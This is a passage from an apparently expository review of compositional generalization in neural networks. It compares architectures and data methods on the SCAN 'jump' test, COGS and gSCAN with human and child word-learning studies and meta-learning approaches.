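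Jiang and colleagues identify two requirements for using a new word in new combinations. First, the network must be trained on each modifier with enough different words to learn it as a general rule, since it could otherwise memorize "walk twice" and "run twice" as separate phrases. Second, it needs enough evidence that the new word is equivalent to the familiar ones. The new word can provide this evidence by sharing many contexts with one other word, or one context with many words. "Jump" appears in only one context, so the amount of evidence depends on how many other words share that context.

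In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) calculated which COGS test sentences the training data support under different assumptions, without training a network. A sentence counts as covered if its structure occurs in the training data and each of its words is allowed in its position. For words like "shark", which appear only alone in training, coverage was zero even when the researchers treated subjects and objects as interchangeable. It rose to 100% once they also grouped words into classes. For words like "hedgehog", which appear in one position in a sentence, treating subjects and objects as interchangeable was enough. The researchers took the classes from COGS, whereas a network has to infer them from examples.

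Zhou and colleagues offer a second explanation, that more varied training data are harder to memorize, while the rules stay the same. To show that repetition does harm, they trained networks on GeoQuery starting with a fifth of the examples and gradually adding the rest. Accuracy fell from 42% to 25%. When they started with a fifth of the place names instead, accuracy fell to 2%.

Memorization explains Patel and colleagues' result less convincingly, because their training set did not grow as verbs were added. A network that memorized every item would have had about as much to store with 100 verbs as with three. But their finding about network size suggests that memorization plays some part.

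Moisio and colleagues provide better evidence for the explanation based on classes. They applied the same idea to whole phrases, using the COGS test that moves phrases such as "the cake on the table" from object to subject. A Transformer got 1.7% of these sentences right at first. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as those with adjectives or relative clauses, raised this to 69%. Adding two more kinds of noun phrase with invented words, along with new verb tenses, raised it to 92%. Adding only the tenses made little difference, as did adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds. Variety helped when it added members to the class that the network had to generalize.

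### What theories of training diversity predict

Entropy is one way to measure the variety of a training set. If p(v) is the share of commands that contain verb v, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v). It equals log₂ n for n equally common verbs and is lower when some are more common than others. In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) tested this measure on a version of SCAN with eight verbs. Every command had two parts, and the test always placed one verb in a part where it had never appeared in training.

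They then varied the entropy of the verbs in the other part from 0 to 3 bits. Accuracy increased with entropy for recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers. At 2 bits, a Transformer scored close to 100% with all eight verbs in unequal shares, but about 80% with only four equally common verbs. Using 3,000 or 6,000 training items made little difference. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that classify images, where the diversity of the training data, rather than its amount alone, drives generalization to new combinations.

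Wold and colleagues moved a verb with many training examples to a new position, so their results do not directly predict what happens to a word with only one. But entropy helps explain why Patel and colleagues' skewed training set failed. With 100 verbs, their linear distribution has the same entropy as about 83 equally common verbs, and their quadratic one the same as about 65. The skewed set has the same entropy as only about 14. A number that low does not always lead to failure, since Jiang and colleagues' Transformer reached 77% with nine verbs in combinations.

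Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy on the "jump" test rose as the combinations of words in the test diverged from those in training, with a correlation of 0.94. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* had proposed that this divergence makes a test harder. Adding verbs to the training data increases the divergence because none of the new verbs appear in the "jump" test.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, ask what a network could learn just by swapping interchangeable pieces of its training items. They count two pieces as interchangeable if they lead to the same output in at least k shared contexts and never to different outputs. An input is covered if a series of such swaps turns it into a training item. The definition applies to inputs of fixed length with a single output symbol, but the idea extends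 naturally to SCAN. "Jump_0" and "jump" can have the same output in a shared context, so one example may be enough to cover a synonym. "Jump" and "walk" always have different outputs, so composed "jump" commands stay uncovered no matter how many verbs the training set contains.

On tasks with randomly chosen rules, Chang and colleagues' networks never did better than chance outside coverage. They learned covered inputs slowly and unreliably when only one shared context supported them. If a network relied on swaps alone, one example would be a weak basis for learning a synonym and no basis for learning a word for a new action. Networks do learn "jump" when there are enough other verbs, so they must be able to use more than swaps. Chang and colleagues suggest that reusing the same operation in different places is one way to generalize beyond coverage.

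*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies models whose internal representations are fixed, so training changes only the final output weights. It assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. It proves that, under these conditions, the output for a new combination is a sum of values for the parts and smaller combinations that occurred in training. For "jump twice", the score of each action would be f₁(jump) + f₂(twice).

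More verbs could help even such a simple model. During training, "twice" would raise the scores of 100 actions a little each instead of three by a lot, so it would give each familiar action a smaller advantage over JUMP. But the added verbs could never move "jump" closer to "walk", because the model's representations do not change. In the networks that learned to use "jump", the embeddings did move closer together, so this theory does not explain an important part of their learning.

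## Network designs and added training data that make one example enough

An ordinary network can use "jump" in new combinations after one example when the training data includes about a hundred other verbs. Several methods achieve this with only SCAN's original three verbs. Most change how the network handles words, and one makes new training items from existing ones. Each method builds in an assumption about how words work, and its results outside SCAN depend on how well that assumption fits the new task.

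### Separate embeddings for a word's role and its meaning

An ordinary network uses a single embedding of "jump" to determine both which actions to produce and their order. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* gives every word two embeddings, a role embedding for the order and a meaning embedding for the actions. This design is similar to the network in the proof that one example of "jump" can be enough.

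For "jump twice", an LSTM reads the role embeddings of the two words. At each step i, its decoder produces attention weights instead of actions. Each word j of the command gets a weight aᵢⱼ, and the weights for a step add up to 1. If the network has learned "twice" correctly, it puts nearly all the weight on "jump" in the first two steps and on the end symbol in the third. The network then averages the words' meaning embeddings using these weights, vᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼmⱼ, and a single layer converts vᵢ into an action. This layer has already learned from the bare command to turn the meaning embedding of "jump" into JUMP, so the output is JUMP JUMP.

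This works only if the role embedding of "jump" is close to that of "walk". To encourage this, training adds random noise to both kinds of embedding and penalizes large values. The noise hides small differences between embeddings, so the network separates two words only if doing so reduces its errors, and giving "jump" and "walk" different roles would not reduce them.

The network carried out 98.8% of the composed "jump" commands correctly, on average over five runs. The next table shows the results when the researchers removed parts of the design.

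| Version of the network | "Jump" (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 98.8 |
| No noise or penalty on the meaning embeddings | 79.8 |
| Decoder also receives its previous action | 68.8 |
| One embedding per word | 63.4 |
| No noise or penalty on the role embeddings | 29.5 |
| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1 |

Without the noise and penalties, the network with two embeddings did little better than Bastings and colleagues' best network after one example (12.5%). Separating role from meaning therefore helps little unless the network also has to discard information it doesn't need. The order of the middle rows is uncertain because some of these versions had standard deviations above 30 points.

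*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, which extended this work in 2025, uses a small problem to show why discarding information helps. The input is three digits, each 0 or 1, and the network must determine whether the number of ones is odd. It first combines the first two digits into an intermediate value, then combines that value with the third digit. The training set leaves out 100 and 110. If the intermediate value records only whether the first two digits differ, the second step gets the same input for 100 as for the training item 010, and the same input for 110 as for 000, so the network answers both correctly. If the value also records which digit was 1, the second step gets an input for 100 that didn't occur in training, and the training data doesn't determine the answer.

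The paper's result on "jump" is one case of a general condition, which has a computer-checked proof. The network's steps must match those of the task, and each intermediate value must keep every distinction the task requires and no others. A network that meets this condition and gets its training items right will generalize, even from one example. The paper also proves that the condition is necessary for guaranteed generalization, assuming that every step has already received its test inputs during training. A network that doesn't meet the condition could still generalize, but without a guarantee.

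Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, separated role from meaning in another way. In their network, a word's meaning depends only on that word, and its role comes from LSTM summaries of the words before and after it. "Jump" in "jump twice" therefore gets the same role information as "walk" in "walk twice". The separation is incomplete because "jump" still affects the role information for "twice".

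This network averaged 91.1% over five runs, but only 78.4% when Russin and colleagues repeated the test over 25 runs. Half of those 25 runs scored at least 91.0%, but some failed almost completely. When they let a word's meaning depend on the rest of the command too, accuracy fell to 42.3%.

*Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* reports 57% for the same design and says the gap arose because the original paper discarded runs with zero test accuracy. However, Russin and colleagues report discarding only runs in which training accuracy never exceeded 10%.

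### A dictionary inside the network

*Lexicon Learning* gives an ordinary LSTM with attention a second way to produce each output symbol, which is to look up the translation of an input word. This extends copying, in which a network can repeat a word from its input, such as an unusual name.

The dictionary is a table L with a row for each input word x and a column for each output symbol w. The entries in a row add up to 1. If aⱼ is the attention the decoder currently pays to word j of the command, the dictionary gives symbol w the probability

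p_dict(w) = Σⱼ aⱼ L(xⱼ, w).

The network mixes this with the probability p_write(w) from ordinary generation:

p(w) = g · p_write(w) + (1 − g) · p_dict(w).

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the decoder's state at each step. If every word translates to itself, the formula describes plain copying.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the network is processing "jump twice", with 95% of its attention on "jump" and a gate of 0.2. Ordinary generation may give JUMP a probability of only 0.01, having learned that JUMP almost never occurs in longer commands. The mixture still gives JUMP a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76. The dictionary can therefore make JUMP likely even when ordinary generation makes it unlikely.

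The researchers fill in the dictionary before training the network. Their most reliable method pairs a word with an output symbol if the two appear in exactly the same training items. "Jump" and JUMP meet this condition with a single item. "Twice" has no partner because no action appears in the answers to all commands with "twice", so the network has to learn that word in the ordinary way. For other languages, the researchers also let several words share a symbol, as "bless" and "blessed" do in COGS, and leave out symbols that go with too many different words.

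With this dictionary, the network averaged 92% on "jump", compared with 0% for the same LSTM without one. The standard deviation was 17 points, perhaps because the LSTM still uses the unusual embedding of "jump" to set the attention and the gate. A dictionary based on how much more often than chance a word and a symbol occur together scored 95% on "jump" but only 2% on "around right", compared with 95% for the stricter rule. In that training set, "around" occurs only with "left", so a statistical method easily pairs it with LTURN. The stricter rule excludes this pair because LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands without "around", such as "walk left".

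The network could not learn a good dictionary on its own. On COGS, it scored 82% with the prepared table, but 56% when it started with every translation equally likely and adjusted the table during training. The researchers point out that a network can easily get every training item right without a dictionary that generalizes, so training does little to make it learn one.

In their vocabulary experiments, Zhou and colleagues created new versions of verbs and actions that they had found with the same kind of rule.

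### Networks in which verbs are interchangeable

*Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2020) proposed building into the network the fact that one verb can replace another. The four verbs form a circle, such as "walk", "look", "run", "jump" and back to "walk", and the four actions form a matching circle. A shift g replaces every verb or action with the one a fixed number of places further on. The network f is equivariant, meaning that f(g · x) = g · f(x), so shifting a command and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then shifting the answer.

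A network can be built so that shifting each verb in a command to the next one in a fixed list shifts the actions in the output the same way. If "jump" follows "run" in the list, a network that correctly turns "run twice" into RUN RUN will also turn "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The network represents each word by a table with one row for each possible shift. Replacing one verb with another only rearranges the rows, and the later layers share weights so that this rearrangement carries through to the output.

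This property is enough to solve the whole "jump" test. A SCAN command contains at most two of the four verbs, so at most two of its four shifted versions contain "jump". The others are in the training set. If the network gets those right, it must get the test command right too. It doesn't need the bare command "jump" in training, because the two circles already pair "jump" with JUMP.

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, list 99.1% accuracy on "jump" for Gordon and colleagues' network and 100% for their own. White and Cotterell's network first replaces each word with the name of its class, so "jump twice" and "walk twice" both become "verb twice". It uses these class names to match each action to a word. A separate part of the network, which treats verbs as interchangeable, then translates each word.

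The new design also lets the network learn more from each example. In Gordon and colleagues' network, a shift changes all the verbs in a command together, so "walk after run" gives the network the answers to four of the 16 commands of that form. In White and Cotterell's network, each verb can change separately once the network knows which action belongs to which word. During training, they tracked the probabilities this network assigned to the correct answers for 16 commands with the same structure. At first there were four different probabilities, each shared by four commands. Later, all 16 probabilities were the same.

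The main limitation is that a person has to list which words are interchangeable. This is easy for SCAN but difficult for a real language, where new words keep appearing and many words belong to more than one class. White and Cotterell suggest that methods like those in *Lexicon Learning* could reduce the need for these lists.

Later work has applied the idea to pretrained models. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) adds equivariance to a pretrained model during further training and includes "jump" among its tests. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) extends SCAN so that eight rearrangements of the words apply, more than in earlier work. In 2025, Wold and colleagues still used Gordon and colleagues' network, with eight verbs, as an idealized comparison for ordinary networks.

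### Swapping words to make new training items

*Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) expands the training data and leaves the network unchanged. If two pieces of text occur in the same context at least once, the method treats them as interchangeable everywhere. For example, it generates "the wug daxed" from "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed".

In SCAN, a piece can have a gap and include parts of both the command and its answer. "Walk" with WALK and "jump" with JUMP are each a complete training item, so they share a context. The method can then use "walk left twice", with the answer LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, to generate "jump left twice", with the answer LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

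Andreas added 395 generated items to the 12,620 original ones. An LSTM with attention then carried out 87% of the composed "jump" commands correctly, up from 0%. On Bastings and colleagues' reversed version of the task, in which the network writes the command for given actions, accuracy rose from 0% to 67%. Only 5% of the "jump" test commands were among the generated items, so the network also handled many combinations that the method had not produced.

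The result depends on three training items, the bare commands "walk", "run" and "look". Andreas notes that without them, an ordinary network would be just as accurate on its training data, but the method could not generate any command with "jump", and test accuracy would fall to zero.

### Longer outputs, COGS and the grid world

The next table compares these methods on other tests. The "longer outputs" test requires outputs longer than any in training. The COGS results all come from *Lexicon Learning*, which also reran word swapping on SCAN and got higher scores than Andreas did.

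| Method | "Jump" (%) | "Around right" (%) | Longer outputs (%) | COGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM with attention, *Lexicon Learning* | 0 | 9 | not reported | 51 |
| Role and meaning embeddings | 98.8 | 83.2 | 20.3 | not reported |
| Role and meaning, Russin and colleagues | 78.4 | 28 | 15.2 | 15 |
| Dictionary, stricter rule | 92 | 95 | not reported | 82 |
| Interchangeable verbs, Gordon and colleagues | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 | not reported |
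| Interchangeable verbs, White and Cotterell | 100 | 100 | 28.5 | not reported |
| Word swapping | 87 to 100 | 82 to 98 | not reported | 48 |

None of the designs tested on longer outputs did well, though White and Cotterell point out that they designed theirs to handle new combinations rather than longer outputs. Their comparison also includes a network with an added memory, trained by reinforcement learning, that scored 100% on all three SCAN tests.

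On COGS, the dictionary raised accuracy from 51% to 82%. Copying alone reached 66%, because many English words also appear in the logical forms. The rest of the dictionary's gain came mostly from verbs, whose symbols often differ from the words in the sentence.

The same tests were much harder for Russin and colleagues' design. A likely reason is that it chooses output symbols using only the meanings of individual words. Every action in SCAN translates a word in the command, but a logical form also contains symbols such as "agent" that no single word provides. The dictionary network can switch to ordinary generation when a symbol has no matching word.

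*Lexicon Learning* also tested English-to-Chinese translation with about 19,000 training pairs. On sentences with a word that occurred only once in training, the best dictionary raised the BLEU score from 17.5 to 19.6, and word swapping raised it to 17.9. That dictionary came from a traditional statistical method for matching words across languages rather than the stricter rule. The network learned to translate "Saturn" reliably from a single example. One-shot learning therefore improved on real sentences too, but far less than on SCAN.

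In gSCAN, replacing one word can change the route, the object or every step along the way. Ruis and colleagues therefore judged that neither interchangeable verbs nor Russin and colleagues' separation would work there without major changes. They did test word swapping:

| gSCAN test | Original network (%) | With word swapping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| Red squares as targets for the first time | 23.5 | 78.8 |
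| "Cautiously", one example | 0 | 0 |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 11.8 |

Swapping helped with red squares because one colour or shape can replace another and the agent can still follow the same path. For example, "red circle" and "yellow square" can provide the parts for "red square". No two adverbs in gSCAN are interchangeable in this way.

But the zero for "cautiously" is weak evidence against word swapping in general. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* points out that Ruis and colleagues applied the method to the commands and grids but not to the actions, so their version could never generate a new example of the agent looking both ways. They also used a recurrent network, and Transformers have since done better on several of the other gSCAN tests.

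### Whether these methods supply the answer

Patel and colleagues object that word swapping adds composed "jump" commands to the training set, so a network that does well afterwards has not shown that it can generalize compositionally. The results support this objection, since five per cent of the test set is about 385 commands, and Lake and Baroni's network had already reached 88% with 32. Andreas's network therefore needed the swapping rule to learn "jump" from one example. The two together did learn it from one, because the rule used only the original training data and had no information about which word the test would involve.

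One could object that all these methods supply the fact missing from the data, that "jump" behaves like the other verbs. This is most clearly true of the interchangeable verbs, where the researchers specify both the class of "jump" and its action. The swapping rule has to find the class itself, but it treats one shared context as enough evidence. The dictionary and the role and meaning embeddings use no list of verbs, but rely on the more general assumption that a word can contribute the same piece of the output wherever it appears.

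One defence of these methods is that the training data also fit the rule that excludes JUMP from longer commands. Russin and colleagues write that it would not be irrational to conclude that "jump twice" is an invalid command. Any learner that interprets the command correctly has to assume something beyond the data, and people may do the same. Andreas notes that people make similar judgements about invented words. In Russin and colleagues' version of the "dax" example, the person learns in advance that "dax" is a verb, which is much of what Gordon and colleagues tell their network.

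This is a good reason not to dismiss a result just because its method has a built-in assumption, but it doesn't show that people make the same assumption. Andreas calls the swapping rule "obviously wrong" as a general principle of language, because some English words, such as "record", can be both nouns and verbs. Under the rule, such words would imply that many other nouns and verbs are interchangeable. People who use "record" both ways don't draw that conclusion, so whatever they assume about a new word must be more selective.

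## How people do with invented words

People also assume more about a new word than they can learn from one example. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) adapted the "jump" test for people to find out what adults assume and how well those assumptions work. Until then, the claim that people pass such tests had rested mostly on thought experiments like "dax twice".

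Participants learned a language of seven invented words and answered each instruction with a row of coloured circles. Four of the words each stand for one colour. The researchers shuffled words and colours for every participant, but in one version "dax" is red, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is, say, yellow. The other three words work on the colours around them:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
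- "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" puts what follows it before what precedes it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. It can also reverse whole phrases.

"Zup" has the same role as "jump" in SCAN. Participants saw it only on its own, and its colour was missing from all the longer answers they studied, but every test instruction contained it. They had three other colour words to learn from, just as SCAN has three other verbs. Their task was harder than SCAN in one way, because they saw only two simple examples of each operation and four longer ones that combined operations, while SCAN has thousands of training commands with "twice".

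Lake and colleagues recruited thirty adults in the United States through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. In each of the first three stages, participants studied the four colour words and two examples of one operation. The researchers then covered up the answers, and participants practised reproducing them and received corrections. The final stage combined all 14 study examples. In every stage, participants then answered new instructions without feedback while the examples stayed on the screen.

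An answer counted as correct only if every circle was right. The researchers excluded five people who missed at least two questions whose answers were visible on the screen. They also dropped 13% of the remaining data, from stages in which someone had not reproduced all the study examples after three rounds. The other 25 people averaged 84.3% on the single operations. The 20 who had passed the last study phase averaged 76.0% on the combined operations. Every test item included "zup", so these figures also measure how well people used it in new combinations. The table shows five of the ten items, with counts that Lake and Baroni published in 2023.

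| Instruction | Correct answer | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| "zup fep" | yellow, yellow, yellow | 22 of 25 |
| "dax blicket zup" | red, yellow, red | 21 of 24 |
| "zup kiki dax" | red, yellow | 19 of 22 |
| "zup fep kiki lug" | blue, yellow, yellow, yellow | 17 of 20 |
| "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" | red, red, red, yellow, green, yellow | 14 of 20 |

With all participants included, accuracy was 72.0%, so the exclusions do not explain the result. Someone who knew that an answer had two circles would guess it correctly only 2.8% of the time. Lake and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the same 14 examples, with 10,000 presentations in all, and none averaged more than 2.5% on the test.

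The study examples fit a rule that yellow never appears in a longer answer, just as SCAN's training examples fit a similar rule for JUMP, but most people evidently did not adopt it.

The human results in Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper on meta-learning come from this same experiment. Participants scored an average of 80.7% over all ten test items and 72.5% on the two whose answers have six circles. No study example had an answer longer than four circles, so most participants could also produce longer answers than they had seen. The 2023 paper added a network trained on many small languages, which matched or exceeded these scores.

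### Three assumptions about words

Many of the participants' mistakes followed a pattern, so Lake and colleagues ran two more experiments on what people assume. In one, 22 people answered questions that had several reasonable answers. In the other, 29 people saw no examples and guessed the answers to seven instructions, such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif".

Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that different words have different meanings. When "dax" meant red and the available colours were red and blue, 20 of the 22 people gave "zup" a meaning other than red, and 18 of them chose a single blue circle. The assumption helps a learner who has seen a word only once, because it rules out meanings that familiar words already have, but it leads the learner to the wrong meaning when the new word is a true synonym, as "jump_0" is for "jump".

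People followed this assumption less often when the examples contradicted it, or when they had six colours to choose from instead of two. Over six such questions, 68.2% of the answers were consistent with it. Lake and Baroni say that neural networks typically have the opposite bias. The Transformers that responded to "jump left twice" with the actions for "walk left twice" may have been showing that bias.

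A second assumption, which the researchers call one-to-one, is that each word stands for exactly one output. Of the 29 people who had no examples, 18 followed it throughout. Someone who chose green for "fep", for instance, would answer "fep fep" with two green circles. With this assumption, a learner who has seen "zup" once, with yellow, can expect yellow when "zup" appears in a longer instruction. But the assumption fails for any word that works like "twice". Two people answered "dax blicket zup" with red, some other colour and yellow, as if "blicket" were a colour name. Mistakes of this kind made up 24.4% of all errors in the main experiment.

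People also expect outputs to follow the order of the words, an assumption called iconic concatenation. Participants kept to this order in 93.9% of answers to three questions that tested it, although no example had shown them how to join words. In SCAN, this assumption would give the right answer for "jump and walk" but not for "jump after walk", or for "jump left", where the turn comes first. In the main experiment, two of the 22 people whose answers counted for "zup kiki dax" wrongly followed the word order and put yellow before red. This kind of mistake accounted for 23.3% of the errors on instructions with "kiki".

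Of the 29 people given no examples, 17 gave answers that fit all three assumptions. When two of the assumptions conflicted, people had no clear preference. In three questions, every available colour already belonged to a word, so a new word had to share a colour or stand for something more complicated, and answers split evenly between the two.

Some network designs that learn "jump" from one example, such as the dictionary in *Lexicon Learning*, rely on similar assumptions, but people seem to apply theirs less strictly. Most people learned "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" from a few examples, even though "fep" and "blicket" break the one-to-one pattern and "kiki" reverses the expected order.

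### What children learn from one encounter

Adults have decades of practice with words. Children usually learn only part of a word's meaning from a single encounter, and many learn nothing.

The classic evidence comes from Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*. They had nursery-school teachers use "chromium" to mean olive green, in passing, with 19 three-year-olds. A teacher pointed out two trays and asked for "the chromium one", adding "not the red one", so a child could fetch the right tray without paying attention to the new word. About a week later, a different adult tested the children in a new setting.

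Eight of the 19 children chose olive when asked to pick the chromium colour from nine. Six of 20 other children, who had never heard the word, also chose olive, presumably because it looked unusual. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013), a review of research on memory and word learning, cites the eight children as evidence of learning but does not mention the comparison group.

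Other tests gave somewhat better evidence that children remembered something from one encounter with the word. Eight children understood a task in which they had to say which words were colours. Four accepted "chromium" as a colour and rejected "tearval", a nonsense word they had not heard before. One child called olive "crum".

The children heard "chromium" twice more from their teachers ten weeks later, and after that their individual results varied widely:

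- Eight children showed no sign of having learned anything.
- Three knew that "chromium" was a colour word and picked olive for it, but still called olive by its old name.
- Two treated "chromium" as another word for green. One of them, asked whether chromium was a colour, replied, "I know, green."
- Only one child had learned the whole meaning and could also produce the word.

The rest showed other partial or unclear patterns, such as remembering that olive had its own name but not what it was. The children who took "chromium" to mean green had also abandoned mutual exclusivity, or had never applied it.

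The best-known part of Carey and Bartlett's work is the quick first step, which they called fast mapping. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) stresses the slow learning that follows. Across the 1978 experiment and a pilot study, only two of 34 children fully learned "chromium". Carey also writes that every child who had picked up the word knew it was a colour word, but at the first test in 1978, three children chose olive for "chromium" and denied that it was a colour, though they may have been guessing.

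Children can remember part of a new word's meaning for weeks. In an earlier experiment, Carey asked three-year-olds to make it so that there was "tiv" green water in a container. They could either add water or let some out. Six weeks later, the same children played a game of opposites. When Carey said "tiv", most looked blank, but about a quarter answered "more" or "less". Those children had worked out roughly what kind of word it was from one use, without anyone explaining it.

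More often, children forget new words. Wojcik describes an experiment by Vlach and Sandhofer in which about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word immediately after learning it, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated its name and had the children say it, just over 60% still knew the word after a month. In another experiment, two-year-olds who had to infer which object a word meant could not pick it out five minutes later from objects that were equally new to them. They could when an adult had named the object directly.

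Children can also tell from the sentence around a new word which class it belongs to, information that networks seem to lack about "jump". Carey describes a 1957 study by the psychologist Roger Brown, in which children watched someone use an unfamiliar tool on an unfamiliar substance. Children who heard "this is a seb" thought the word meant the tool, those who heard "this is some seb" thought it meant the substance, and those who heard "this is sebbing" thought it meant the action. The scene was the same each time, so the difference came from grammar the children already knew.

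For some words, hearing more examples is not enough. Carey reports that children can recite numbers long before they understand them. Once they know what "one" means, they take another six to eight months to learn "two". During that time, they grab a handful of pennies when asked for two. They know that "two" contrasts with "one", but not which number it means. Carey argues that children must first build a new concept of number.

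These studies mainly tested whether children knew what a word referred to or what kind of word it was, so they are weaker evidence about using words in new combinations. For instance, the test question for "chromium" used nearly the same phrase the teacher had used to introduce the word.

### What people bring to the task

Lake and colleagues tried to limit how much English could help participants. They chose operations that no single English modifier expresses, and word orders that would sound unnatural in English. But the participants still knew that words keep their meanings from one sentence to the next and that longer phrases are built from shorter ones. The networks, which started from random weights, could learn this only from the 14 examples.

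Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of examples a person needs. Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation by Rice on eleven children who knew no colour words. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects, and then 52 to learn "green". Four of them still could not tell the two words apart after 1,000 further trials. In Carey and Bartlett's own study, where the children already knew some colour words, those who knew nine or more learned no more about "chromium" than those who knew four or fewer. Carey and Bartlett concluded that a child has to know at least one colour word before learning another quickly. Rice's children may have differed from theirs in other ways, but the contrast resembles the effect of adding verbs to SCAN.

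A computer simulation gave a similar result. In *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning*, networks modelled on regions of the human brain formed a representation of a new word after 1 to 10 learning events if they already had knowledge of speech sounds and concepts. Without that knowledge, they needed 40 to 100.

Schooling may also matter. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, taught adults a reasoning task based on Sudoku. Most of those who mastered it did so within ten practice trials and could then solve puzzles unlike the ones they had practised on. But fewer than half of participants found a valid strategy, and those who did were more likely to have completed algebra and geometry in high school. The task did not involve language, so the result may not apply to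 invented words, but it suggests that adults differ considerably in how well they generalize from a few examples.

The other large difference is that people could look at the examples while they answered, whereas the recurrent networks saw only the test instruction. Lake and colleagues let people do this so that they could measure generalization without the limits of memory. Given how quickly children forget new words, adults might also have scored much lower if tested a week later without the examples. A closer comparison would give a network the study examples with each question, as Lake and Baroni did in 2023.

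## Training networks on many small languages

Meta-learning gives a network practice at learning words, which the adults who learned "zup" already had. The network trains on thousands of small tasks that use the same words with different meanings, and each task includes study examples that show the current meanings. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it has to work out a new language from the study examples in its input.

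### Reshuffling the verbs of SCAN

*Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning* (Lake, 2019) applied this idea to SCAN. In each training task, or episode, the verbs "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" were randomly assigned to the four actions, so "jump" might mean LOOK in one episode and RUN in the next. "Twice" and the other modifiers kept their meanings throughout. The network received 20 commands with their answers and had to carry out 20 others. A network that had memorized one answer to "jump twice" would have been wrong in most episodes.

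Lake used an LSTM with an added memory for the study examples. Let qₜ be the encoder's summary after word t of the command, Kᵢ its summary of example command i, and Vᵢ a summary of that example's answer. The memory returns Mₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢVᵢ, where the weights aₜᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the examples with the highest product qₜ · Kᵢ. The decoder uses both qₜ and Mₜ, so the action it writes for "jump" can depend on the example that defines "jump" in the current episode.

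Lake tested the network on the normal pairing of words with meanings, the only one of the 24 possible pairings left out of training. The memory held just four examples, the bare commands "jump", "walk", "run" and "look". After 10,000 training episodes, the network carried out 99.95% of the composed "jump" commands correctly. The same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way, got 0.03%.

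Unlike in the 2018 test, the training episodes drew on all of SCAN, so the network had already read "jump" in every kind of combination and written JUMP in every kind of answer. In 5 of the 23 training pairings, "jump" had its normal meaning while other verbs had swapped theirs. In a harder version, Lake added 20 verbs and 20 actions and made sure that "jump" never meant JUMP during training. The network still scored 98.71%. An ordinary network trained on the enlarged vocabulary scored 12.26%, although it had 23 other verbs to learn from.

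Lake had similar success with "around right" (99.96%) after adding two invented directions and reshuffling all four. But the network reached only 16.64% on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, even with 100 study examples.

The method can also teach mutual exclusivity. In each episode, Lake gave a network the meanings of three out of four words and left it to infer the fourth by elimination. The network was right every time when tested on new pairings of words and meanings.

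### One episode, step by step

Lake and Baroni extended the approach in their 2023 paper and called it meta-learning for compositionality. They used a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which took the study examples and a query (an instruction without its answer) as one long input. The modifiers now also changed from episode to episode. Each of the 100,000 training languages had four colour words and three modifiers with randomly generated rules. In one language, the modifier "lug" acted on the single word before it, u, and the phrase after it, x, to produce x u x u u.

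The main test was the language from the human experiment, which Lake and Baroni had kept out of training under any renaming of its words and colours. With the words used earlier, its 14 study examples are:

| What the examples show | Study examples |
|---|---|
| Colour words alone | "dax" → red; "wif" → green; "lug" → blue; "zup" → yellow |
| "Fep" | "dax fep" → red, red, red; "lug fep" → blue, blue, blue |
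| "Blicket" | "wif blicket dax" → green, red, green; "lug blicket wif" → blue, green, blue |
| "Kiki" | "dax kiki lug" → blue, red; "lug kiki wif" → green, blue |
| "Kiki" with "fep" | "lug fep kiki wif" → green, blue, blue, blue; "lug kiki wif fep" → green, green, green, blue |
| "Kiki" with "blicket" | "wif kiki dax blicket lug" → red, blue, red, green; "wif blicket dax kiki lug" → blue, green, red, green |

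Suppose the query is "zup fep kiki lug". "Zup" appears only once in the table, by itself, paired with yellow. The two examples of "fep" show that it triples the colour before it, so "zup fep" is yellow, yellow, yellow. The example "lug fep kiki wif" shows that "kiki" moves the whole tripled phrase behind whatever follows. "Lug" is blue, so the answer is blue, yellow, yellow, yellow.

During training, the network had to answer queries like this for one language after another, and backpropagation adjusted its weights after each batch of 25 episodes. The network also had to reproduce the answers to the study examples. In the main version, Lake and Baroni replaced a fifth of the correct answers to queries with the kinds of mistakes people make, to model people's errors as well as their successes.

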